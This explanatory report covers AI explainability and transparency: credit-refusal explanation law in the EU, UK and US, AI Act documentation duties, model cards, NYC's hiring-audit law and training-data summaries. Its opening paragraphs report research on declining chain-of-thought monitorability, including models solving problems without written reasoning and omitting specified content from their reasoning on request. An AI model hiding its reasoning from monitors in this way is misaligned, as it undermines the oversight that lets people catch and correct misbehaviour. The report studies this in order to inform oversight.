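These results mostly concern models from 2025 and early 2026, and the latest evidence suggests the situation is getting worse. On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published its tests of the monitorability of recent models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a system misbehaving, partly by reading its reasoning text. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

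The news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous best of about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when a tester tells them to, but they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no data on how often this happens in ordinary use.

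The more a model can work out without writing, the less it needs to put its reasons in the text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, reports that models that predict text better after their initial training can work out more without a chain of thought. Some architecture changes also increase this ability, and later training can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

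Developers have been fairly open about their models becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, and Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though still legible. But Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading developers publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, and that their methods differ too much to compare one company's models with another's.

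### Could the text serve as a legal reason?

Suppose the lender let a language model decide on loans and sent each refused applicant the model's chain of thought. The EU's top court requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", but the text the model wrote before refusing may omit the factor that decided the outcome. The applicants in Arcuschin's experiment would have received a sensible paragraph about debt and income, and would have disputed those reasons instead of the real one. On this evidence, a chain of thought is probably not an adequate explanation by itself.

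A lender can check a model's stated reasons by giving it the same application again with the religion, the age or the postcode changed. It should run each version several times, because the model's answers vary. The law accepts a human loan officer's written reasons, which can also hide a prejudice, but nobody can repeat the officer's decision in this way. A lender that uses a model can, so it has little excuse for sending out reasons it has not checked.

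However, Bürger and colleagues stress that such experiments show how often a fact influences a model's answers, and cannot establish whether it influenced a particular answer. The lender could honestly tell an applicant that the model refuses people like them more often when the file mentions a career break, but not that the career break was the reason for this refusal.

The lender may not even have the full text of the model's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), in May 2026 OpenAI gave its customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and some Anthropic models left the reasoning out by default. A summary can omit reasons even when the full text includes them.

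A safer approach would be to use the language model only to extract facts, such as income and missed payments, from an applicant's documents, and to compute the score with a readable formula. The lender would have to check the extracted facts, and the applicant could too, but the reason for the refusal would be in the formula.

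## How regulators judge whether an explanation is adequate

A researcher can check an explanation of a model by running the model thousands of times, but an authority usually starts with a complaint and a letter in which a company explained, or failed to explain, why it turned someone down. The published decisions make it fairly clear which letters are inadequate, but they show much less about how an authority would find out whether a specific, well-written letter was true.

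### Refused credit cards in Berlin and Hamburg

In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after a complaint about one credit card application. The bank's system had asked for the customer's personal details, income and occupation, added information from outside sources, and refused the application without giving a specific reason. The customer had a good score from the credit agency SCHUFA and a high regular income, so they asked why. According to the authority's annual report (BlnBDI, *Jahresbericht 2023*), the bank gave general information about its scoring procedure but refused to tell the customer why it considered them a poor risk.

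The authority found that the bank had breached the GDPR's right of access, its safeguards for automated decisions and its general principle of transparency. It expects a bank to give concrete information about the data it used, the factors in the decision, and the criteria for refusal as they applied to the customer, who could not sensibly contest the result without it. "Our system considers income, employment and payment history" would fail this standard, while "Your file shows one missed payment, which brought your score to 520, and we require 560" would probably pass.

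BlnBDI took into account the bank's high turnover and that it had deliberately designed its application and disclosure process this way. It reduced the fine because the bank admitted the breach and had already begun to change the process. The bank accepted the fine, so no court reviewed BlnBDI's interpretation of the law. The EU's top court took a similar view in Dun & Bradstreet about two years later.

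Hamburg's authority imposed a larger fine, €492,000, on a financial company in 2025. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) reports that an automated system had refused several customers' card applications although their credit was good. When they asked for reasons, the company did not adequately meet its duties to inform them. The announcement does not detail what the company told them, so the case is a poor guide for other lenders. The authority reduced the fine considerably because the company had worked hard to improve its process, and the company accepted the decision.

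### The Uber and Ola drivers

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One case concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber's message to one driver described the alleged behaviour, but its messages to the other three gave no details of what they had supposedly done.

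Uber argued that people had made these decisions, because its software looked for fraud using dozens of rules and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. For three of the four drivers, the court was not persuaded, because Uber had not explained how the reviewers influenced the outcome and there was no sign that anyone had asked the drivers for their side. It therefore treated those decisions as solely automated and held that Uber had wrongly refused to explain them. The fourth driver lost on both points because a personal interview before the deactivation made human involvement plausible.

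So the driver who received the most informative message had the weakest legal claim. Under the GDPR, a court considers whether an explanation of the logic is adequate only after finding that the decision was automated.

The other cases concerned how the companies matched drivers with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud. Ola's drivers also asked about their "earning profile", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on all three rulings, the companies had to disclose the factors in a decision and their weight "at an aggregate level", and the information had to be complete enough for the driver to understand the reasons for the decision.

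These requirements can conflict because, as Górski pointed out, weights across all cases may not explain the decision in a particular case. Metikoš reads the rulings as requiring a real explanation, but a company could cite their wording on aggregate weights to justify sending every driver the same list, which would not have satisfied the Berlin authority.

Metikoš is more critical of the restriction to fully automated decisions, because an algorithm can be crucial even when a person makes the final decision. Austria's data protection authority took the broader view in 2020 and granted a request about an only partly automated decision.

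Uber did not comply. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber gave two of the drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, more information about the human review that the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing about the profiling, the factors or the logic. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court held that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties, with another €4,000 accruing each day. ADCU is the drivers' union and backed the case, but *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a record from the EU agency Eurofound, gives the same figures. The judge thought Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers*.

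Uber thus paid more over two drivers' explanations than either German company paid. A daily penalty suits this duty well because it continues until the company provides the explanation, whereas a company can pay a one-time fine and still not explain.

A newer case challenges the decisions themselves. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation claims that Uber breaches the GDPR by automatically setting drivers' pay and allocating rides. If the foundation wins, Uber will not be able to remedy the breach by explaining those decisions better.

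### Guidance in Britain

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the Alan Turing Institute published *Explaining decisions made with AI* in 2020. It distinguishes six types of explanation:

- rationale: why the system reached this result;
- responsibility: who built and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review;
- data: what data went into the decision, and how the organisation used it;
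- fairness: what the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether it treated this person equitably;
- safety and performance: how accurate, reliable and secure the system is;
- impact: how the organisation considered the system's effects on people and society.

An organisation decides which types of explanation to put first based on the setting, the stakes, the data, the urgency and the audience. For a refused borrower, these would normally be rationale and data. The list is useful for checking that an explanation is complete, but most of it concerns the system and the company behind it. A lender could therefore explain five of the types very well and still not mention the missed payment that led to the refusal. The guidance discusses the limits of explanation tools at length, but it is not a statutory code and does not set a minimum level of accuracy for explanations.

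The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions automatically on most legal grounds, unless the decisions rely on sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which is close to the distinction the Amsterdam court made. The ICO put its explanation guidance under review after the Act passed.

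The new safeguard requires "information about" the decision and does not mention reasons. A British applicant can still use the right of access to ask for the logic involved. But the EU court decided Dun & Bradstreet after Brexit, so UK courts may take it into account but do not have to follow it.

### NIST's four principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a standards agency and does not fine anyone. Its *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) nevertheless separates the issues more cleanly than most legal texts. A system should:

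1. give evidence or reasons for its outputs (explanation);
2. give them in a form the intended audience understands (meaningful);
3. give reasons that correctly reflect how it produced the output (explanation accuracy);
4. operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output (knowledge limits).

The Berlin bank failed the first two principles because it gave no reasons for its decision, and the information it did give meant nothing to the customer. A lender that told a customer their income was the reason, when the model had lowered their score because of their postcode, would meet the first two principles but fail the third. NIST also distinguishes between the accuracy of an explanation and the accuracy of the decision, so a lender can accurately explain a bad decision. The fourth principle has no close equivalent in the German and Dutch cases.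 It would apply if a lender used a model trained on salaried employees to score a freelance musician. The honest explanation might then be that the model should not have produced a score.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, warned in a short 2023 report on explainable AI that people may misinterpret explanations, or rely too much on a system because it provides them. An authority concerned about these risks would examine what applicants did after reading a letter explaining a decision, as well as what the letter contained.

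### Specific reasons in American credit law

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and a rule called Regulation B. A lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must state its reasons or tell the applicant of their right to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones.

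Regulation B expressly bars lenders from explaining a refusal only by saying that the applicant did not meet their internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. Every refused applicant could be told that they did not meet the lender's standards, so the statement doesn't explain any particular refusal. A reason such as "insufficient projected income" identifies a factor, so the applicant can check the figure, correct it or ask for a smaller loan.

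However, the second answer is lawful only if projected income was the actual reason. The official commentary on the rule requires the reasons to describe the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored". In a 2023 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the rule, gave the example of an algorithm that refuses someone because of their profession. "Insufficient projected income" would then probably be unlawful, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered because it predicted income. An applicant who trusted the letter might send in payslips, which would not change the decision. Nobody can therefore tell from the wording alone whether the explanation is lawful.

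In an earlier circular, from 2022, the CFPB rejected the excuse that a model is too complex to explain. It added that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, and that a lender using them must be able to validate the approximation. The circulars are the CFPB's interpretation of the law, and it can withdraw such guidance quickly, as it did with 67 documents at once in May 2025. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons does not depend on the circulars, because it comes from the statute, the regulation and the official commentary.

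The American standard is also modest in some ways. The commentary advises against giving more than four reasons. A lender need not tell the applicant how a factor counted against them, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary also allows a lender to choose the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with either the average among people who only just passed or the average among all applicants.

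This choice can change the answer. Under the leaflet formula, an applicant with an income of $50,000 and one missed payment scores 500 + 100 − 60 = 540, 20 points too few. The averages below are invented.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100 | 70 | None | 140 | 40 |
| Missed payments | −60 | −10 | 50 | −30 | 30 |

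A notice that compares the applicant with people who just passed would give the missed payment as the only problem, while one that compares the applicant with everyone would give income as the main problem. Both notices would be accurate under the commentary, but the applicant would respond to them quite differently. Shapley values have the same reference problem, though lenders were applying this rule long before anyone used Shapley values to explain models.

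### What the standards test

| Standard | Intelligibility | Completeness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin authority | The customer must be able to follow the decision | Data, factors and the criteria applied in this case | The reasons must be sound, but the authority describes no test |
| Amsterdam court | The driver must understand the reasons | Factors and their aggregate weight | Not at issue, as Uber gave no account of the logic |
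| ICO and Turing | Plain language that suits the audience | Six types, of which the organisation picks the relevant ones | Advice on tools, with no required level |
| NIST | "Meaningful" | No separate principle | "Explanation accuracy" |
| US credit law | Specific reasons, though not how they counted | All principal reasons, usually four at most | Only factors that the lender actually considered or scored |

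All of them require explanations to be intelligible in some form, and they differ most on completeness. American law and NIST are the most explicit about faithfulness. But requiring a true explanation is different from checking that it is true, and none of the three European cases was decided by such a check. The Berlin bank had given no individual reasons, and Uber had explained the wrong part of the process. Both failures were clear from reading what the company had supplied.

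This is arguably a sensible use of scarce staff. Missing explanations are easy to detect, and a regulator would reasonably ask why a bank's letters contain no reasons before auditing its model. Authorities may also do more testing than their short public summaries show.

Regulators are less likely to see an inadequate explanation if the decision looks right to the person who received it. The card applicants in Berlin and Hamburg had good credit, so their refusals looked wrong. Someone with a mediocre record who received the same letter would have had less cause to complain, and someone given a specific but false reason would have had almost none. Fines for vagueness also encourage companies to write specific letters, which is an improvement only if the reasons are true. The Vienna court in Dun & Bradstreet went further and appointed an expert, but CK had two contradictory results to show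 the court.

### What testing would take

An inspector who wanted to test a refusal letter could proceed as follows:

1. Recover the model, the pass mark and the applicant's data as they were on the day, and check that together they produce the refusal.
2. Make the change that the letter describes, and see whether the outcome changes.
3. Change facts that the letter leaves out, such as age or postcode, and see whether any of them matters more.
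4. Compute the explanation again with another reference, and ask the lender to justify its choice if the main reason changes.
5. Compare the results with decisions about real applicants, because a dishonest developer can build a model that behaves well on artificial cases.

Authorities already have most of the powers they would need. Under Article 58 of the GDPR they can demand information, carry out audits and enter premises to examine equipment. For high-risk systems, the AI Act will add access to documentation and datasets and, where other means are not enough, to source code. A lender that bought its model may be unable to hand over a working copy, and in that case the inspector would have to go to the seller as well.

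Missing records are a bigger obstacle, because the first step is impossible if the lender has retrained its model and kept no copy of the old one. The AI Act will generally require deployers to keep a system's logs for at least six months, and Regulation B requires lenders to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months. A dispute like CK's can outlast both periods. Even while the records exist, they are of little use if they contain the applicant's data but not the version of the model that scored it. A lender should archive the model version, the inputs, the pass mark, any human override, and the method and reference behind the explanation.

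Many data protection authorities already report that they lack staff, but they would not have to test every letter. If 5% of a lender's refusals gave a false main reason, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If 1% did, the sample would have to be about 300 for the same chance. The lender could run the first four steps on such a sample every year and keep the results. The inspector would only have to choose the cases and repeat some of the tests.

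## Algorithmic transparency: disclosing how a system works and performs

Algorithmic transparency means disclosing a system's purpose, inputs, design, accuracy, errors for different groups and known limits. These disclosures are meant to reveal patterns, such as a model underrating the self-employed as a group, that even truthful explanations of individual refusals cannot show.

One accuracy figure is rarely enough to show how well a system performs. Suppose the seller of a credit-scoring model tests it on 1,000 past borrowers, 900 of them employees and 100 self-employed, and it is wrong about 45 of the employees and 25 of the self-employed. The seller can truthfully advertise 93% accuracy, although the model is wrong about a quarter of the self-employed. The kind of error matters too. A lender's accounts will show when it has approved a bad borrower, but its records cannot show how often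 it refuses good ones, because they never get the chance to repay.

Different people need different parts of this information. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at one technology company who had built systems in which several language models work together. Some wanted developers to see the inner workings so that they could find faults, while others thought users mainly needed to know the system's limits. One pointed out that products very rarely come with a list of their limitations, although they do come with lists of capabilities.

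Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Get Your Act Together*, observe that computer scientists tend to treat transparency as a property of a model, whereas the law treats it as a quality of the interactions between a system and the people around it. The AI Act follows the legal approach by requiring high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Accurate instructions may therefore fail this requirement if only a statistician could follow them.

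### What the seller must tell the lender

A high-risk system must come with instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what these must contain, and most of that information would help the lender oversee the score.

| What the provider must state | What the lender can do with it |
|---|---|
| The intended purpose | Avoid using a consumer-credit score for something else, such as screening tenants |
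| The expected accuracy, the measures behind it, and circumstances that could affect it | Notice when the model does worse than promised, for instance in a recession |
| Foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Set rules for staff before something goes wrong |
| Performance for specific groups, "when appropriate" | Send applications from badly served groups to a loan officer |
| Specifications for the input data, "when appropriate" | Record payment holidays in the way the model expects |
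| Technical means of explaining an output, "where applicable" | Answer a refused applicant |
| Human oversight measures | Teach staff when to overrule the score |
| Changes planned in advance, and maintenance | Know when to test the score again |
| How to collect, store and interpret the logs, "where relevant" | Reconstruct a disputed decision |

Without this information, human oversight is mostly a formality. A loan officer who sees only a score of 520 has no reason to doubt it. If the officer also knew that the model is wrong about a quarter of self-employed borrowers, they would have good reason to check a freelancer's bank statements.

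The phrase "when appropriate" is the weak point. The seller must disclose overall accuracy but could argue that giving figures for the self-employed was not appropriate, and the lender might never find out that the seller had them. A careful lender would ask for them in the contract.

For now the lender can rely only on the contract. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 13*, the duty does not apply to Annex III systems such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027, and systems already on sale by then may be exempt.

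If the lender substantially modifies the model by retraining it on its own customers' data, the lender becomes the provider. Under the 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original seller must then hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the lender targeted access for testing.

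### What regulators and the public get

The provider must also write a much longer technical file before it sells the system, and keep it up to date. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, this file is for national authorities and for notified bodies, the organisations that certify some high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the file's contents, which include the system's general logic, what the designers optimised the system for, the trade-offs they made, and signed and dated test reports. The file must also cover accuracy for specific groups, and this requirement isn't limited by the words "when appropriate", so an inspector may learn how accurate the system is for the self-employed borrowers even if the lender isn't told.

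The lender has no general right to see this file. Providers of credit-scoring systems also assess their own compliance, so perhaps nobody outside the company will read the file until an authority asks for it. Since the 2026 amendment, small and medium-sized firms and somewhat larger "small mid-caps" may use a simplified form.

A file describes the system as its makers built it, and logs record what it did afterwards. *Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's site, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets a minimum list of log entries only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. It does not specifically require credit-scoring logs to include the model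 version or the pass mark.

Logs can also omit what people did with the output. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from poor delegation or oversight. A log might show that the model gave an applicant a score of 520 and that an officer confirmed the refusal, but not that the officer never opened the application.

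The public can read about the system in an EU database. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires the provider to enter the system's purpose and a "basic and concise description" of its inputs and operating logic. The provider must also upload the instructions for use, so someone refused a loan could in principle look up the accuracy figures that the provider gave the lender.

The applicant would first have to know which system the lender uses, and the database may not show that. According to the European Commission's *Article 49* page, deployers must register only if they are public bodies or act on behalf of one, so a private lender's name need not appear. Systems for police, migration and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, and those entries omit the operating logic and the instructions.

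### Documentation for general-purpose models

The language model behind the lender's chatbot can also write poems and computer code, so no single accuracy figure would describe it. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, its provider must document how it trained and tested the model, including the evaluation results, and provide this to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must also give developers who build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both duties if their parameters, architecture and usage information are public, unless they pose systemic risks. The public summary of training data is a separate duty.

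Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Nearly 1,000 participants helped to develop it, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). Companies that sign the code can fill in a standard form, the *Model Documentation Form*, which sets out who may see each answer.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream developers |
|---|---|---|---|
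| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion | The same range |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons for the main design choices in training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Methods for detecting bias in the training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computation used for training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |

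The authorities see the information in their columns only after the AI Office requests it, and the request must be limited to what is strictly necessary. Developers should receive the information meant for them without having to ask.

The lender is one of those developers, and it most wants to know how often the chatbot will be wrong about loans. The form has no field for error rates. The minimum list on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page doesn't include them either, though it covers the model's architecture, licence, maximum input size and types of training data. The official text in *Annex XI* (2024) requires detailed evaluation results only for models with systemic risk, and those results go to the authorities.

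The lender can ask the model's maker for more information. In AGORA's copy of the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories promise to provide further information that a developer needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. They must also keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. But the maker has probably never tested the model on this lender's loan terms, so the lender would learn more by asking the chatbot a few hundred typical customer questions and checking the answers.

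The code only encourages signatories to consider publishing any of this documentation.

### Model cards and system cards

Developers published descriptions of their models before any law required it. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that a trained model come with a short document stating its intended uses and its test results, broken down by group where relevant. A system card also covers what surrounds the model, such as filters and usage rules, and often reports safety tests. Companies use the two names loosely. Google publishes model cards for its Gemini models, while Anthropic and OpenAI publish system cards for comparable products.

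| | Model or system card | Annex IV technical file |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read it | Usually anyone | Authorities and notified bodies |
| Who decides what it contains | The developer | The law |
| Can outsiders compare products? | Only where developers report the same tests | No, because the files are confidential |

A model card reaches more people, but its author can leave out whatever looks bad. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of more than 32,000 model cards, which found that the information was often lacking and uneven. It also cites a Stanford index that scores developers of large models on 100 indicators. The average score fell by 17 points from 2024 to 2025, but the index changed its indicators and added companies in 2025, so the fall does not necessarily mean that each company became more secretive.

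Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy. All three groups mainly wanted transparency to ensure accuracy and privacy. Only 28% of the users thought that current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policy experts. The figure for the policy experts is less reliable, because the researchers recruited many of them through personal contacts. The gap between users and builders is unsurprising, since benchmark scores help someone choosing a model for a product much more than someone wondering whether to believe an answer.

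### Registers of government algorithms

Some governments publish lists of the algorithms they use. Britain has a standard form for describing such tools, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, and made it mandatory for central government departments in 2024. In March 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained that only 33 records had appeared by January 2025.

The Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022. When the Dutch Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organisations in 2024, they reported 433 AI systems, of which only about 5% were in the register. The Dutch figure is more informative than the British one because the auditors compared the register with their own count. Both registers have since grown, but growth alone does not show how many systems are still missing.

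New York City publishes an annual report on its agencies' algorithmic tools. The state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, has criticized the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools (City & State, 2026). A city spokesperson replied that the March 2026 report documented a record number of tools. This could mean that agencies had become more open, were using more AI, or both.

### New York City's hiring law

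New York City also went further than most governments by making private companies publish test results. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year and the employer has told candidates about it. The employer must also post a summary of the audit results on its website.

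The main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but this is a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that published a ratio of 0.3 would still have met its duty to publish.

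A good ratio can also mislead. If a tool scores candidates, the audit counts how many people in each group scored above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could report equal rates for men and women even if that 5% were all men.

Merging data causes a similar problem. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The tool advances 60 men and 30 women for the first job, and 30 men and 60 women for the second. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.5, but across both jobs the tool has advanced 90 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, a perfect ratio of 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance appears to tell auditors to merge data in this way, even across employers. Missing data makes the results even less reliable. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools that seemed acceptable could have had impact ratios below 0.8, depending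 on the race and sex of applicants whose demographic data were missing.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13, or fewer than 5% in each case. Consumer Reports, which carried out a study with Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, concluded in *New Research* that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

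Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year looking for audits. By November 2024 they had 44 documents covering 116 audits, and had found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. To their knowledge, the city kept no public collection of the audits. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, replacing it, so only someone who had saved the old one could compare the two.

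### Why silence was hard to interpret

It is tempting to conclude that the other 373 employers in the student survey broke the law, but Wright and colleagues did not. An employer could have posted no audit for any of several reasons:

- It used no automated tool.
- It used one but decided that the law did not cover it.
- It used a covered tool and ignored the law.
- It posted the audit somewhere the students did not find it.

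Employers have a lot of room to rely on the second reason, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a person's discretion. An employer whose recruiters see a ranking can decide that the ranking is just one consideration among many, and it doesn't have to disclose that decision. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell compliance from a breach.

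The city had the same difficulty. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller called the responsible department's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The department had particular trouble identifying breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits, according to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Among 32 companies, the department had found one possible breach and the state auditors found 17 that it had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) by RiskTemplate, a company that sells compliance documents.

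These are only possible breaches, so even the state auditors did not fully settle which employers the law covered, but they showed that someone who looked harder would find more possible breaches. The department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

Better inspections would help, but changing the duty itself would probably help more. Every large employer could be required to state either that it uses no automated hiring tool, or which tool it uses and why it thinks the law does not apply. Saying nothing would then be a breach, and inspectors could check a sample of the stated reasons.

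The AI Act will require providers to register a system listed in Annex III even if they conclude that an exemption takes it out of the high-risk category, and to name the exemption. The original Act also required a short summary of the grounds for that conclusion, but the 2026 amendment removed this requirement. Outsiders will be able to see which providers have claimed an exemption and which exemption they claimed, but they will have to ask an authority to find out whether it applies.

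## Data transparency: disclosing what a model was trained on

Many people who want to know what data a model was trained on never use the model. A novelist who has no dealings with the lender or its chatbot may still want to know whether the company that made the chatbot's language model copied their novels.

### Who wants the information

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) names several groups that should benefit from disclosure, but these groups need very different amounts of detail.

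| Who | What they want to find out | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Rights holders, such as a novelist or a newspaper | Whether the developer used their work, and where it got the copy | A list of works, or a way to look one up |
| People whose posts or messages are in the data | Whether the developer used data from a service they use | The names of services, with dates |
| Researchers looking for bias | How well the data covers different groups and languages | Counts for each group, and preferably samples |
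| Developers who build on the model | Whether the data suits their own users | Languages, regions and the date of the newest data |

No single document suits all of them. The lender could not tell from a list of ten million book titles whether the model was trained on enough Dutch to serve Dutch customers, and a count of Dutch words would not help the novelist. The demands can also conflict. Researchers would learn most from the data itself, but publishing it would expose the people whose messages are in it.

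Researchers also want to know whether they can believe a model's test results. A group of them warned in a brief to a US appeals court that undisclosed training data can conceal "benchmark contamination", according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). This happens when the training data contains a test's questions, so a high score may reflect memory more than ability.

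The practice of documenting training data goes back to *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which proposed that datasets come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. A datasheet describes a dataset's purpose and contents, how the data was collected and cleaned, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. The AI Act has adopted the term, and requires the technical file for a high-risk system to include "datasheets" on the training data where relevant. But that file is confidential, so the public cannot use it to learn about the past borrowers whose records trained the lender's scoring model. The Act's duty to publish a summary of training data applies only to general-purpose models.

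### The EU template, field by field

Article 53(1)(d) of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using the form the Commission issued on 24 July 2025. The duty covers open-source models and every stage of training. It does not cover documents that a finished chatbot looks up to answer a question, such as the lender's loan terms, unless the model learns from them.

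In the table, a token is a word or part of a word, and a crawler is a program that visits web pages and copies them.

| Field | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Size | One of three bands for each type of data. For text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more |
| Content | A general description, such as fiction, press articles or source code |
| Dates | The month and year of the newest data, and the collection period for scraped data |
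| Languages and other traits | The languages covered, and regional or demographic traits if the information is readily available |
| Public datasets | The name of each "large" one, with a link, and a general description of the rest |
| Licensed data | Whether the provider has licences from rights holders, and for which types of data |
| Other private datasets | Names if the public already knows them, otherwise a general description |
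| Scraped websites | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| User data | Whether the provider used data from people's use of its models or other products, and which products |
| Synthetic data | Which other AI models generated training data |
| Other sources | A description, for example of books that the provider scanned |
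| Processing | How the provider respected rights holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content |

Smaller companies may list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The opt-outs matter because EU copyright law generally lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has reserved that right.

The size bands are so wide that researchers can learn almost nothing from them. A model trained on 2 billion tokens of text, for example, falls in the same band as one trained on 9 trillion, which is 4,500 times as much.

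The rule for public datasets leaves a bigger gap. A dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the provider used. If a provider used public datasets with 1 trillion tokens of text, the threshold would be 30 billion tokens. A collection of 150,000 novels, at about 130,000 tokens each, would have 19.5 billion tokens, so the provider could leave it unnamed and include it in a general description of its smaller datasets.

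The list of domains covers only websites that the provider scraped itself or had others scrape for it. Developers get a lot of web text from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. The template treats such archives as public datasets, so a provider that relied on Common Crawl would have to name and link to it but not list the websites in it.

Trade secrets explain much of this unevenness. The Act's recitals say that the summary should be "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed", and the Commission set a different level of detail for each kind of source. It requires the most detail about public datasets, which anyone can already inspect, and the least about licensed data, on the grounds that the rights holders are parties to the contracts. That reasoning is weaker for individual authors, because a publisher or collecting society may have signed on their behalf.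 The Commission also does not require providers to disclose the exact mix of sources, to protect how they select data and train models.

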